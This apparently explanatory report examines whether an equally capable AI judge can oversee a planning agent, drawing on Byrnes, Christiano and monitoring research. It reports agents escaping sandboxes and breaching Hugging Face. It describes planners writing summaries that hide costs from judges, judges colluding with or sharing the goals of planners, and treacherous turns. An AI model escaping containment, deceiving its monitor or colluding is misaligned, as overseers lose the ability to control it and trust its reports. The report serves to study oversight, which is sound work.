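# Can an equally capable AI judge oversee a planning agent without sharing our goals?

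## What does it mean for one AI system to judge another's plans?

AI oversight means checking that an AI system does what the people responsible for it want. People can do this themselves when the system only answers short questions. It gets harder when the system runs by itself for hours or months, writing code, sending messages and spending money, because nobody has time to read everything it produces and some of it is hard to follow. Developers therefore pass part of the checking to other AI systems, which researchers call amplified oversight. How well this works depends partly on the system being checked. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses *monitorability* to mean how well an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

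One proposal is to have an AI system's plans approved or rejected by a second system that is roughly as capable. The first system is the planner, the second is the judge, and the people on whose behalf both should act are the principal. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objects that a judge as smart as the planner would already have to be an aligned AI (one that tries to do what the principal wants), which nobody yet knows how to build. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what a planner does, how the judge relates to it, and what "as smart as" means.

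### How a planner chooses

Suppose a manufacturing company puts an AI planner in charge of its purchasing for six months. The planner can read stock levels and old invoices, write to suppliers, and sign contracts within a budget. The company tells it to keep the factory supplied and costs down. Before any contract goes out, an AI judge must approve the plan behind it.

In the first week the planner finds that three firms supply the same valve. It considers giving the whole order to one of them, and predicts a discount of perhaps 8 per cent and a greater risk that one late shipment stops the production line. It scores that outcome, finds that the risk outweighs the discount, and tries a variant with a penalty clause for late delivery. It keeps predicting and scoring new variants until they stop getting better.

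That is the planning loop. The part of the planner that predicts what a plan would lead to is its *world model*, and the part that scores the predicted outcomes is its *critic*. In symbols, if the world model gives outcome $o$ the probability $P(o \mid p)$ under plan $p$, and the critic gives that outcome the score $V(o)$, the planner is looking for a plan with a high value of

$$\sum_o P(o \mid p)\, V(o).$$

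A planning agent can't examine every possible plan. It starts from the ones its learned habits suggest, so it finds a plan the critic rates well, but rarely the one the critic would rate highest.

Language models don't have separate components for predicting and scoring, as some game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero do. Much of their planning takes place in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and some probably takes place inside the network without being written down. The loop still fairly describes what a system must somehow do when habit isn't enough. A buyer can reorder printer paper without thinking, but when the only supplier of a part goes bankrupt, somebody has to imagine alternatives and work out where each would lead. Planners are useful because they can handle new situations like this, but their plans are hard to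 check for the same reason, since the judge may be given a plan that nobody has seen before.

Nothing in the loop makes the critic's scores agree with what the principal wants. Suppose training has left the purchasing planner with a critic that in effect scores only spending over the six months. A valve contract with a very low price now and a steep increase in month seven will score well. The world model may predict the increase accurately, but the critic gives it no weight. The company needs the judge to stop this contract, but if approval also raises the score, the loop will favour a summary for the judge that leaves out the price increase.

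### Where the judge stands

A developer can use a judge in training, before the planner handles real invoices. The planner writes practice plans, the judge scores them, and the training process adjusts the planner towards whatever scored well. A judge used this way is called a *reward model*. Schneier's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Reward Modeling of Generative AI Systems* quotes a research abstract that describes the usual method, in which developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to fine-tune a language model. The study sorted the features of the training data into desired values and undesired "spoiler" features, and tested how closely the reward model's scores followed each. This matters because the planner can learn the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores confident summaries too highly, the planner learns to write confident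 summaries, and keeps writing them after the reward model is no longer in use.

Approval before action means that the judge must approve a plan before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, its programming agent, works this way. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes auto mode as deciding whether the agent's next action may go ahead. The purchasing judge has the same job. Judging at this stage can prevent harm altogether, but the judge has to decide quickly and predict the consequences, and each false alarm leaves the factory waiting for valves.

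The third possibility is to review the records afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how the leading AI companies do this. AI monitors (judges that watch the planner at work) read transcripts of what the companies' internal agents have done and flag anything suspicious. Human reviewers then examine the flagged cases and decide how to respond. A reviewer of the purchasing records in month eight would have a far easier task than the judge who approved the valve contract, because the price increase would appear on the invoice, but by then it would be too late to refuse to sign. After-the-fact review suits harms that a company can undo, or a long run of small harms in which catching the first prevents the rest.

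### Not sharing goals with whom?

The phrase "a judge without shared goals" has two readings, and people slide between them.

Saying that a judge doesn't share goals can mean that it doesn't share the *planner's* goals. Companies make a similar separation when they don't let buyers audit their own contracts. The right judge for a purchasing planner focused on six-month spending would care about the company's long-run health and not at all about that spending.

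Or it can mean that the judge doesn't share the *principal's* goals. Such a judge doesn't care how the company fares. Training may have left it with an aim its developers never intended, or (some people hope) with no aim at all. It might understand better than anyone at the company that the month-seven increase will hurt, but this knowledge alone gives it no reason to reject the contract. It needs some other reason to base its verdict on what it knows, perhaps a reward for accurate reports or a rivalry with the planner.

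The question is harder, and the proposal more interesting, if the judge does not share the principal's goals. A developer who could reliably give a highly capable judge those goals could presumably give them to the planner too, and would then have much less need of a judge. The proposal is therefore useful only if it works before developers can do this reliably. In this report, "shared goals", without qualification, means goals that the judge has in common with the principal.

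Both readings can also apply to the same judge. If the planner and judge are copies of one model, and training has distorted that model's goals, the judge may lack the principal's goals and share the planner's. It would then approve the valve contract for the same reason the planner proposed it, without the two communicating or colluding. A judge whose goals differ from both the principal's and the planner's would not approve the contract for that reason, but it might strike a bargain with the planner instead of reporting it.

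### Equal in what?

Equal capability means comparable general ability to reason and plan. Roughly, if the purchasing planner and its judge swapped roles, the company would notice no difference in the quality of the work. The two can still differ in what they know and how long they have to think. By month four, the planner has read thousands of supplier emails and tried out hundreds of variants of each contract. If the judge gets a two-page summary and a minute to think, its equal ability won't help it much with facts it never sees.

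The imbalance can also favor the judge. A company can let its judge read the planner's chain of thought, or give it a hundred times the computing power for each decision. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor got better at catching a strong agent when it had more computing time for each case. Access to the agent's chain of thought also helped, and it increased the benefit of additional computing time.

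A developer can often get the same level of performance from a larger model that thinks briefly or a smaller model that thinks at length. In another of the paper's results, the smaller model was easier to monitor, though it used more computing in total. Two planners may therefore be equally capable, as measured by the tasks they complete, and still differ in how hard they are to oversee. This means that knowing a judge is as capable as a planner isn't enough to tell whether the judge will do its job.

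### Able enough to catch the planner, safe enough to leave alone

The argument for using a judge as capable as the planner is that a weaker one would miss problems in the planner's plans. A weak judge might check the price of the valves and the supplier's credit rating but miss that one clause of the contract, combined with a separate maintenance agreement, lets the supplier set its own prices from month seven. Worse, a planner with a good model of the judge can predict which documents it reads closely, and plans that put the cost elsewhere will get past the judge. A more capable judge is the obvious remedy, but one that can follow everything the planner does is the same kind of system that made the company nervous in the first place, so somebody has to oversee it too.

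*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks whether the monitors are both smart enough to understand every trick the monitored AIs may be using and "dumb enough" that nobody need worry about the monitors themselves betraying us. The supplement is pessimistic about all such schemes, arguing that if you can't get one AI to do good work for you, adding more is unlikely to help, and that complicated set-ups mostly make the point of failure harder to see.

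Complexity does hide failures. But making a judge able enough conflicts with keeping it safe enough only if the ability to see through a trick and the ability to carry out a betrayal emerge at about the same level of capability, and the supplement doesn't show that they do. Spotting a bad clause with the whole file open and an hour to read it may take much less capability than inventing the clause, or than deceiving the company over many months. The OpenAI results on computing time support this, since a weak monitor closed some of the gap without becoming a stronger model. There may, then, be a range of judges that are both able enough and safe enough. How wide that range is, and whether it survives as planners improve, are empirical questions. An equally capable judge is appealing because it would keep pace with the planner by construction, but the company could no longer infer from the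 judge's weakness that it is trustworthy.

### What developers do in late 2026

AI judges like this are already in routine use. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning about them.

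In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, written for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of the agents working inside the companies. Such a monitor is close to an equally capable judge in practice, and it directly raises the worry about copies with misaligned goals.

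OpenAI has published the most detail. In October 2026, after its agents broke out of controlled research environments, it described a system with several layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first scan the working model's internal activity, and a random 5 per cent of what they clear still gets further review. An AI reviewer then reads recent conversations, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. The largest training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, go straight to this reviewer. When the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and can write and run its own code to do so. People get involved last, when the system alerts them.

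OpenAI tested the system on a replay of its worst known case, in which its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them), more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes. These are good response times, but they are weaker evidence about how the system would handle a planner that expects the monitor and plans around it. OpenAI had also strengthened the system after the same incident it replayed in the test.

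Outsiders can't yet tell how well such monitoring works overall. Anthropic and OpenAI test their after-the-fact review with synthetic attacks, transcripts they write to resemble sabotage, but GovAI finds the published results insufficient. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had flagged independently, which proves little if employees catch only the obvious cases. While testing new models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

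Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer to verify or falsify its safety claims. For monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six such claims. One is that the monitors would detect agents going rogue inside the company. Another concerns whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Separating these claims is useful because evidence for one may not support the other. For example, a purchasing judge that catches every planted bad contract has shown that it can recognise bad contracts, but not that it will report a real one that suits its own ends.

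Few outsiders have been able to test either claim. OpenAI signed up four organisations as embedded assessors in November 2026, including Apollo and METR. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from safety researchers that the assessors have narrow scopes, no access to the company's internal messaging and limits on which employees they may talk to. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that include four claims for Apollo to assess, one of which is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. None of the four is explicitly about whether the monitors are trustworthy. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors once, and it and OpenAI have agreed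 in principle on a broader assessment but not yet on its scope.

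## Why might an equally capable judge already have to be an aligned planner?

The objection comes from an exchange of online comments. Byrnes (2025) had argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that future AI will be much harder to align than today's language models. He expects researchers to invent *brain-like AGI*, an artificial general intelligence that learns and plans roughly as human brains do, and so could found and run a company without help. Its goals would come from its reward function, the code that scores how well it is doing. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what that code should be.

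A commenter replied that programmers probably wouldn't write this code by hand, because human values are so hard to express that way. They would train a reward model instead, as they do now. The commenter thought this could work because evaluating something is often easier than producing it, and because spam filters and the reviewers at top machine-learning conferences are hard to fool. The commenter added that developers can make the judge as smart as the system it scores, which they already do when they build both from language models. As contrary evidence, the commenter mentioned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had decided against learned reward models for its reasoning model R1-Zero, because a model in large-scale training may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

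Byrnes answered that none of this helps with a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it gets the chance to do something drastic, such as copying itself onto the internet. Developers improved spam filters by noticing failures and fixing them, which doesn't work when the first failure is irreversible. He also wrote that an equally smart judge wouldn't work for more powerful AIs whose smartness involves planning ahead, brainstorming and continuous learning. If such an AI is planning towards a bad end, a judge that is just as smart "would (I guess) have to be" planning towards a good one. The judge would then be an aligned AGI, which we don't know how to make.

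Developers already pair language models with equally capable judges. Byrnes's reason for expecting a problem with future systems depends on where a system's abilities come from. In *Foom & Doom 2* he gives a "somewhat-made-up" example of a model attempting a difficult proof. Before any training, its chance of success is $10^{-50}$. Learning to predict human text raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on feedback raises it to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 per cent. The text stage multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$, and the later stages together multiply it by 300. If these figures are even roughly right, a planner and a judge built from the same text-trained model get nearly all their ability from imitating people, so making them equally capable takes almost no extra work.

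Brain-like AGI would have no such stage. It would acquire its skills by pursuing rewards, so a developer who wanted an equally skilled judge would have to build a second reward-pursuing system and worry about what goals it had learned. Byrnes expects language models to become more like this if developers rely more on reinforcement learning and let the models keep learning during use, so his objection doesn't depend entirely on a new kind of AI.

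### The argument in steps

Byrnes's reply is two sentences long. It seems to have four premises:

1. The planner is powerful because it plans ahead, searches through many ideas and goes on learning.
2. A judge that is just as smart must have these abilities too.
3. A system with these abilities uses them towards some end.
4. Unless that end is a good one, nobody can rely on the system's verdicts.

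Therefore, a judge that is just as smart as the planner, and whose verdicts people can rely on, is already an aligned AI.

This is a good reply to the commenter, who had proposed a judge as smart as the planner. But it isn't a complete argument against AI judges in general, because it doesn't cover a judge that is less smart than the planner but still good enough. To rule that judge out, Byrnes would need to add that only a judge as smart as the planner can judge it adequately.

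He may not have meant to go that far. He hedged with "I guess", he was answering one point among several in a comment thread, and the part of his post about using AIs to oversee AIs relies on other arguments, so it would be unfair to treat his reply as a finished proof. But the idea behind it matters for every use of a judge, not only the one the commenter had in mind. The commenter was talking about reward models, which score an action after the system has taken it, when a treacherous turn has already happened. A judge that approves plans beforehand avoids this timing problem, but it still has to recognise the bad plan. If that takes planning ability, the four premises apply to this judge as well.

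### Matching the planner and judging it well enough

Premise 2 runs into the earlier point about the valve contract: spotting a bad clause may take less ability than inventing it.

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) offers some evidence that judging is the easier part. It points out that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the systems they score. Often the reward model is only a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a general-purpose model.

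I think this evidence is weaker than it seems. The added layer can be small because the large model underneath already understands the text. So the evidence shows that turning understanding into a verdict takes little extra machinery, but it leaves open whether a small system could do the understanding. It is still a problem for Byrnes, because a developer who adds a scoring layer to a capable model gets a capable judge without first building a second planner and giving it good goals.

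Byrnes's own research is a better counterexample. He believes the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain's reward function, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he guesses that this takes the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If he is right, something far simpler than a planner can score one well enough to give it fairly decent motives.

Another commenter under the post also asked how the parts of the brain that do the scoring, which make up roughly a tenth of its volume, can supervise the much larger part that learns and plans. Byrnes replied that neither part is a self-contained agent with goals, so comparing them to one agent supervising another is misleading. He added that people do get around their own reward functions, for instance by taking Ozempic to subvert the drive to eat.

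Still, the example shows that Byrnes can't hold that every adequate scorer must be as smart as what it scores, and he doesn't claim that. He wants what he calls "non-behaviorist" reward functions, which respond to what a system is thinking as well as to what it does. A purchasing judge that sees only contracts and summaries can't see what the agent is thinking. His view seems to be that a simple scorer could work if it had the right access and somebody knew what to write in it, and that a smarter scorer would still need both.

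He has other arguments against relying on a weaker judge that looks only at plans or behaviour. Strong optimisation against a trained scorer finds the scorer's mistakes, and a planner that has been learning for six months has information its supervisor lacks. The objection needs these arguments to cover weaker judges, because the four premises alone don't show that the company needs an equally capable judge to catch the price increase.

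### Could the judge simply aim to be accurate?

Someone might accept that an equally capable judge has to plan but deny that it needs any view about what is good for the company. Perhaps the only goal it needs is to give correct verdicts.

This is different from a judge with no goals at all, and it fits better with what judging involves. Byrnes, in reply, describes using planning to decide what to do "and think next". Suppose the purchasing judge has access to thousands of emails and an hour to examine one contract. It has to decide which emails to open, whether to look for a separate maintenance agreement, and when to stop looking. It bases these choices on what it expects to learn. So even a judge that never signs a contract or sends a message plans towards a goal, but that goal can be as modest as finding out what this contract will cost.

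Byrnes's other writing allows for such a judge. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, published in January 2026, he argues that it is hard to get things done without wanting them to get done. But he denies that every motivation leads to *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as money, power and their own survival. That tendency comes from preferences about the future, especially weeks, months or more ahead, because power takes time to gain and use. A judge that cared only about getting the present verdict right would have much less reason to seek power.

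He also thinks that an AI without preferences about the future would achieve little, and that its makers would soon lose out to a less careful company. This worry applies less to a judge, because the planner does the ambitious work and the judge only has to investigate it.

This judge would be hard to build. Suppose the company rewards it according to how often its forecasts come true. It might learn to reject every unfamiliar supplier, because their deliveries are harder to predict. Its record would then be excellent even though it was judging suppliers badly. Worse, a judge that cares about its record over the coming year has a preference about the future after all, and could improve that record by influencing events as well as predicting them. The developer needs the judge to care about whether each verdict is true, not about its record, and that distinction is hard to teach through reward.

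Byrnes raises a related problem about training planners. Penalizing a planner for lying also penalizes it for getting caught, and it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Training a judge has the same problem. People can check a judge's forecast of valve prices when the invoice arrives, but they can't check its verdict on a plan that none of them understands, so training can't directly reward the judge for getting that verdict right. A judge that had learned to be accurate only when somebody could check would pass every test and still fail on the plans for which the company most needed it.

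Accurate forecasts also don't determine which plans to approve. The judge may correctly predict that a contract will save 8 per cent and make a production stoppage somewhat more likely, but someone still has to decide whether the saving is worth the risk. If the contract is for valves, the company can decide that itself. But if a plan has ten thousand consequences, the judge has to choose which ones to report, and it can't choose well without some idea of what the company cares about.

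If a developer built a judge that sincerely tried to give accurate and relevant verdicts, it would be an aligned AI in the sense of trying to do what the principal wants, at least while it was judging. Byrnes's conclusion would then be true, but less discouraging than it sounds. When he says that nobody knows how to make an aligned AGI, he is thinking of a system that can pursue large projects for years without turning on people. Getting a system to care about one verdict for one hour might be much easier, and the four premises give no reason to think otherwise.

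One can also question whether a judge needs good goals to give reliable verdicts. A judge with bad goals might report honestly if honesty served those goals well enough. Byrnes would presumably answer that a judge capable of foresight will notice when honesty stops serving its goals, and a reply to him would have to address the judge's incentives rather than its motives.

### The circle and the ladder

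If the argument works, using an equally capable judge to solve alignment is circular. To get a trustworthy planner, the company would first need a trustworthy judge, which is itself a planner. A second judge to oversee the first would have the same problem.

The usual proposed solution is to work up to the planner in steps. People begin with an AI weak enough for them to check thoroughly. Once they trust it, they use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and they repeat this until they reach the planner. Each judge only has to be close enough in capability to the system it checks, even if it is weaker than the planner, and people never have to trust a powerful AI that nothing trustworthy has examined.

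This has the shape of a proof by induction, with a trustworthy first system and a step that passes trust upwards. In a proof, however, the step always works. If each step of a ladder fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With twenty steps and a 2 per cent chance of failure at each, the chance that every step succeeds is about 67 per cent. A developer could use forty smaller steps, but this helps only if halving the size of a step cuts its chance of failure by more than half. That could happen if supervision is easy when the gap in ability is small, but not if most failures come from something that every step repeats, such as a flaw in the training method.

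Byrnes raises a problem that comes before any of this arithmetic. He regards language models as basically fine, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he doubts that they are competent enough to make a huge difference. He doesn't know how to make the more powerful AIs he expects next trustworthy, even when they are weak, so there is no trustworthy early version to supervise the stronger ones. He also thinks that supervising a stronger AI could corrupt a system that started out trustworthy, since the supervisor would have to learn the stronger one's new ideas.

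A language model might serve as the first supervisor in the chain, overseeing a weak brain-like AI whose tricks it might well be able to detect. Byrnes's pessimism makes most sense if there is a wide gap between the most capable language model he would trust and the least capable brain-like AI worth supervising. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views Byrnes criticises in the post, disputed in the comments that there is such a gap. He thinks developers could move continuously from one kind of system to the other, probably by using language models as components, and that a less capable version would come before a full AGI of the new kind. He also expects several of today's safety techniques to carry over.

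If Greenblatt is right, developers could start with a trustworthy judge and probably move through a good many more capable ones. But Byrnes expects the reinforcement learning and continuous learning that would make language models more capable to also make them less trustworthy. At some point, the judges could stop being trustworthy. Developers might not notice when, since an AI that is nice looks the same from outside as one that is nice only until an opportunity comes along. I find this more worrying than having no trustworthy judge to start with, which developers would at least know about.

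### Christiano's Planning AI and its supervisors

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described a more hopeful picture in a December 2022 written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company that was also working on alignment. In this picture, developers use Supervisor AIs to evaluate a random sample of a Planning AI's decisions. Suppose this works well enough that any action the planner knows people would dislike on reflection predictably gets a low reward. The rewards then rank actions by how good they are, and training selects a model that tries to produce good actions.

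In this setup, the supervisor is an extra output on the same underlying model as the planner, not a second planner with its own agenda. Training rewards it for accurate answers. People, with help from AI, judge both the accuracy of those answers and the consequences of the planner's plans. Both outputs draw on the same data, and training shapes the model's internal workings to help with both jobs. The supervisor therefore keeps up with the planner by design, and its standard of accuracy comes from people rather than from another AI that already has to be aligned.

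Alfour asked how supervisors could learn to evaluate complex and dangerous plans when developers can't safely include such plans in training. Christiano responded by asking what would allow the planner, but not the supervisor, to generalise to those plans. His question is a good challenge to the assumption that planners will improve while judges don't.

However, a model may understand something when it plans and not use that understanding when it answers questions, a possibility that Christiano's own research addresses. The purchasing model might predict the month-seven price increase correctly but still say the contract is cheap when asked, because the people who rated its answers in training looked only at the first six months. Sharing a model gives the supervisor access to what the planner knows, but the supervisor's answers may not reflect it.

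Christiano named two main ways the scheme could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or training might produce a deceptively aligned model. Such a model earns high rewards only because doing so serves its long-term objectives, and it pursues those objectives once it meets conditions that training didn't cover. He uses Supervisor AIs to deal with poor evaluations but doesn't present them as a remedy for deception, which is close to what Byrnes means by a treacherous turn.

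Christiano and Byrnes disagree mostly about Christiano's last step, from rewards that rank actions correctly to a model that tries to act well. Byrnes expects a planner trained on its behaviour to learn not to get caught. If the supervisors catch every bad action in training, a planner that wants to do good and one that wants to avoid getting caught will behave identically there and earn the same rewards, so better judging can't tell them apart. Which one the developers get depends on what motives training tends to produce, and they can't learn that from the rewards.

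Byrnes suspects that Christiano has always had in mind AI systems that mainly imitate people. Such systems might pick up good motives along with the behaviour they imitate. This may explain part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the Planning AI that Christiano described to Alfour learns by reinforcement.

They also differ about how much experiments would help. Christiano thought that if deceptive alignment turns out to be a problem, there is a better than even chance that researchers can study it in the laboratory first. Byrnes writes that the lack of a scheming AI slightly below human level to experiment on isn't what is holding him back. If Christiano is right, the company could test the purchasing judge on planners that have learned to deceive but are too weak to do much damage, and find out whether it catches them before relying on it for anything stronger.

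## Does judging a plan require the ability to plan?

Byrnes's reply assumes that a judge as smart as the planner would also have to plan. But judging may not require planning, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku. Solving one takes a long time because you have to try many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Some plans are also much easier to check than to find, and for the simplest sort of planning, computer scientists have worked out how hard it is to find a plan and how hard it is to check one.

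### Checking a plan by stepping through it

The simplest kind of planning is *classical planning*, which treats the world as a list of conditions, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the conditions it makes true or false. The planner knows for certain which conditions are true at the start and what each action does.

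Suppose the purchasing planner has only four actions, and that none of the conditions below is true at the start.

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a quote | nothing | quote valid | nothing |
| Reserve the money | quote valid | money reserved | nothing |
| Sign the contract | quote valid, money reserved | contract signed | money reserved |
| Take delivery | contract signed | valves in stock | nothing |

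Suppose the goal is to have valves in stock, and the planner proposes to get a quote, sign the contract, reserve the money and take delivery. The judge checks each step in order, keeping a record of what is true so far. It stops at the second step because signing the contract requires reserved money. If the planner swaps the two middle steps, every precondition holds and the valves arrive. The judge can check both plans without considering alternatives or knowing why the valves are needed. A short program could do this, and a plan twice as long would take about twice as long to check.

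Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. Four conditions allow 16 possible situations, but 30 conditions allow more than a billion. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. For example, to see whether one situation can lead to another, a program can try every possible halfway point and check each half the same way. With 30 conditions, it stores only about 30 situations at a time, but it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

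PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. They are at least as hard as anything in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it. Bylander showed that planning stays PSPACE-complete even when actions are simplified to at most two preconditions and two effects each, and that this result doesn't depend on how the planner works.

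This result is about the worst cases, and most purchasing problems are far easier, so it doesn't show that any particular valve plan was hard to find. But the example does show that a judge with no ability to plan can check a classical plan it could never have found.

### What the formal result leaves out

Checking a plan is quick relative to the plan's length, but a plan can be vastly longer than the description of the problem it solves. Suppose you want to turn on all 30 switches in a row, and they all start off. You can turn on a switch only when every switch to its left is on, and doing so turns all of those off again. The rules fit in two sentences, yet the shortest plan has $2^{30}-1$ steps, which is more than a billion. If actions never undo anything, the shortest plan is no longer than the list of conditions, and Bylander showed that the problem drops to NP. But many purchasing actions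 do undo things. Signing a contract, for example, uses up the reserved money. No company's plan has a billion steps, but an agent that works for six months may take so many that its judge checks only a summary of them.

Classical planning also assumes that the effect of every action is certain. If each of twenty deliveries may arrive on time or late, one plan has about a million possible histories. The judge can simulate a sample of them, which works well for estimating the average cost but badly for finding rare disasters. If one history in 10,000 shuts the factory for a month, a thousand simulated runs will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A better way to find it is to work backwards from a shutdown to what could cause it, which is planning with a disaster as the goal.

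The judge also has to predict how other people will respond to the plan. A supplier that reads the contract and sees that the company has dropped its only other supplier will raise its prices. To predict those prices, the judge has to work out the supplier's best move, which means doing some of the supplier's planning. It can do this without wanting what the supplier wants, just as a chess commentator can find White's best move without wanting White to win.

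The most serious omission concerns what counts as success. By stepping through the plan, a judge can confirm that the valves arrive and, if somebody has written a list of forbidden conditions, that none of them occurs along the way. But some harms aren't in the plan, because the plan only makes them possible. For example, the supplier might be able to triple its price through some series of moves after the last step. To check for this, the judge has to work out whether any plan leads from the final situation to a bad one, which is the problem that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete. So even in this very simple model, a judge can tell without planning whether a plan works, but it has to plan to tell what somebody could do afterwards.

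The same is true of a judge that has to decide whether the planner chose well. Bylander also looked at the problem of deciding whether a goal can be reached within a given number of steps, which in general is as hard as deciding whether it can be reached at all. To confirm that a plan is the shortest, the judge has to rule out every shorter one.

### Asking what a step is for

Suppose the planner submits a forty-step plan for buying the year's valves. Step 23 cancels a small standing order with a second supplier, and the planner's stated reason is that this saves an administration fee. No rule forbids the cancellation, and the valves arrive with or without it.

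The judge could begin with a mechanical test, deleting a step and checking whether the plan still reaches its goal. If it does, the step is either wasteful or there for some other reason. Testing all forty steps this way takes only forty more checks and no search. But the test would also flag a sensible backup order, which looks unnecessary as long as the main order arrives. And it would miss a step that serves two purposes, such as choosing a valve that fits only one supplier's pipes, because the factory needs some valve and the step therefore looks necessary.

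To do better, the judge has to ask what purpose cancelling the order might serve. It might guess that the cancellation makes the company dependent on a single supplier, and look for other steps that fit. Step 9 is to sign the contract whose price rises in month seven, and step 31 is to send the company's spare moulds to the same supplier. Each step has an innocent explanation, but together they leave the company unable to refuse the price increase. The judge is using means-end reasoning in reverse, working from the actions to an end that appears nowhere in the plan.

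The planner may not have intended any of this. If its critic counts only six months of spending, the planner may have cancelled the order just to save the fee. The company ends up in the same position either way. A judge that looked only for bad intentions would miss the problem, so it also has to consider what the steps make possible.

Judging the plan probably takes less planning than writing it did. The planner had to choose forty actions from a huge number of possibilities, while the judge is given those actions and has to think of the few outcomes that would seriously hurt the company. But a judge that couldn't plan at all would have no way to start looking for those outcomes.

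### Wentworth's dispute with Christiano and Leike

Alignment researchers have argued about this for years, usually by asking whether verification is easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that verification is easier and gave this as one of five reasons for optimism about a plan in which AI systems do alignment research and people evaluate it with AI assistance. He noted that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, and that employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes.

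His best figures come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12. Separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, and more often on the top-rated papers, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since they can share a mistake.

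Leike himself gave exceptions, such as that writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He also warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and that nobody knows how much easier evaluation is than doing the work when there is no feedback from the real world. If you suspect that code is dangerous, you can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it yourself may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. A judge that approves contracts before anyone signs them has the same problem.

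Christiano took a similar view in 2022, writing that verifying work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. For example, testing whether a graphics chip works is far easier than building one.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this belief explains most of his disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he thoroughly researched a random item in his house, he would usually find it was bad in ways that he hadn't noticed but that made his life worse. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they won't know what to pay attention to. In the comments, he adds that one hard-to-verify property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it.

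Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large amount of code for an app. He doubts he could verify that the code does what he wants and has no security holes, because stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. Wei uses nearly the same example to make the opposite point. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly check that it works. The two views are compatible because Wei is asking whether the site does what it should, while much of Wentworth's worry is whether the code also does something it shouldn't. Classical planning has the same distinction between checking that the valves arrive and checking that nothing bad can follow.

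Several people who replied to Wentworth objected that he had replaced "easier" with "easy". One argued that a fridge's hidden flaws matter only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them. Another pointed out that nobody has turned choosing the best fridge into a computation, so complexity theory doesn't tell us much about it. This is a fair criticism of Wentworth, who had called the problem "not in NP", but it applies equally to Leike, who includes the belief that NP problems are hard to solve in his evidence.

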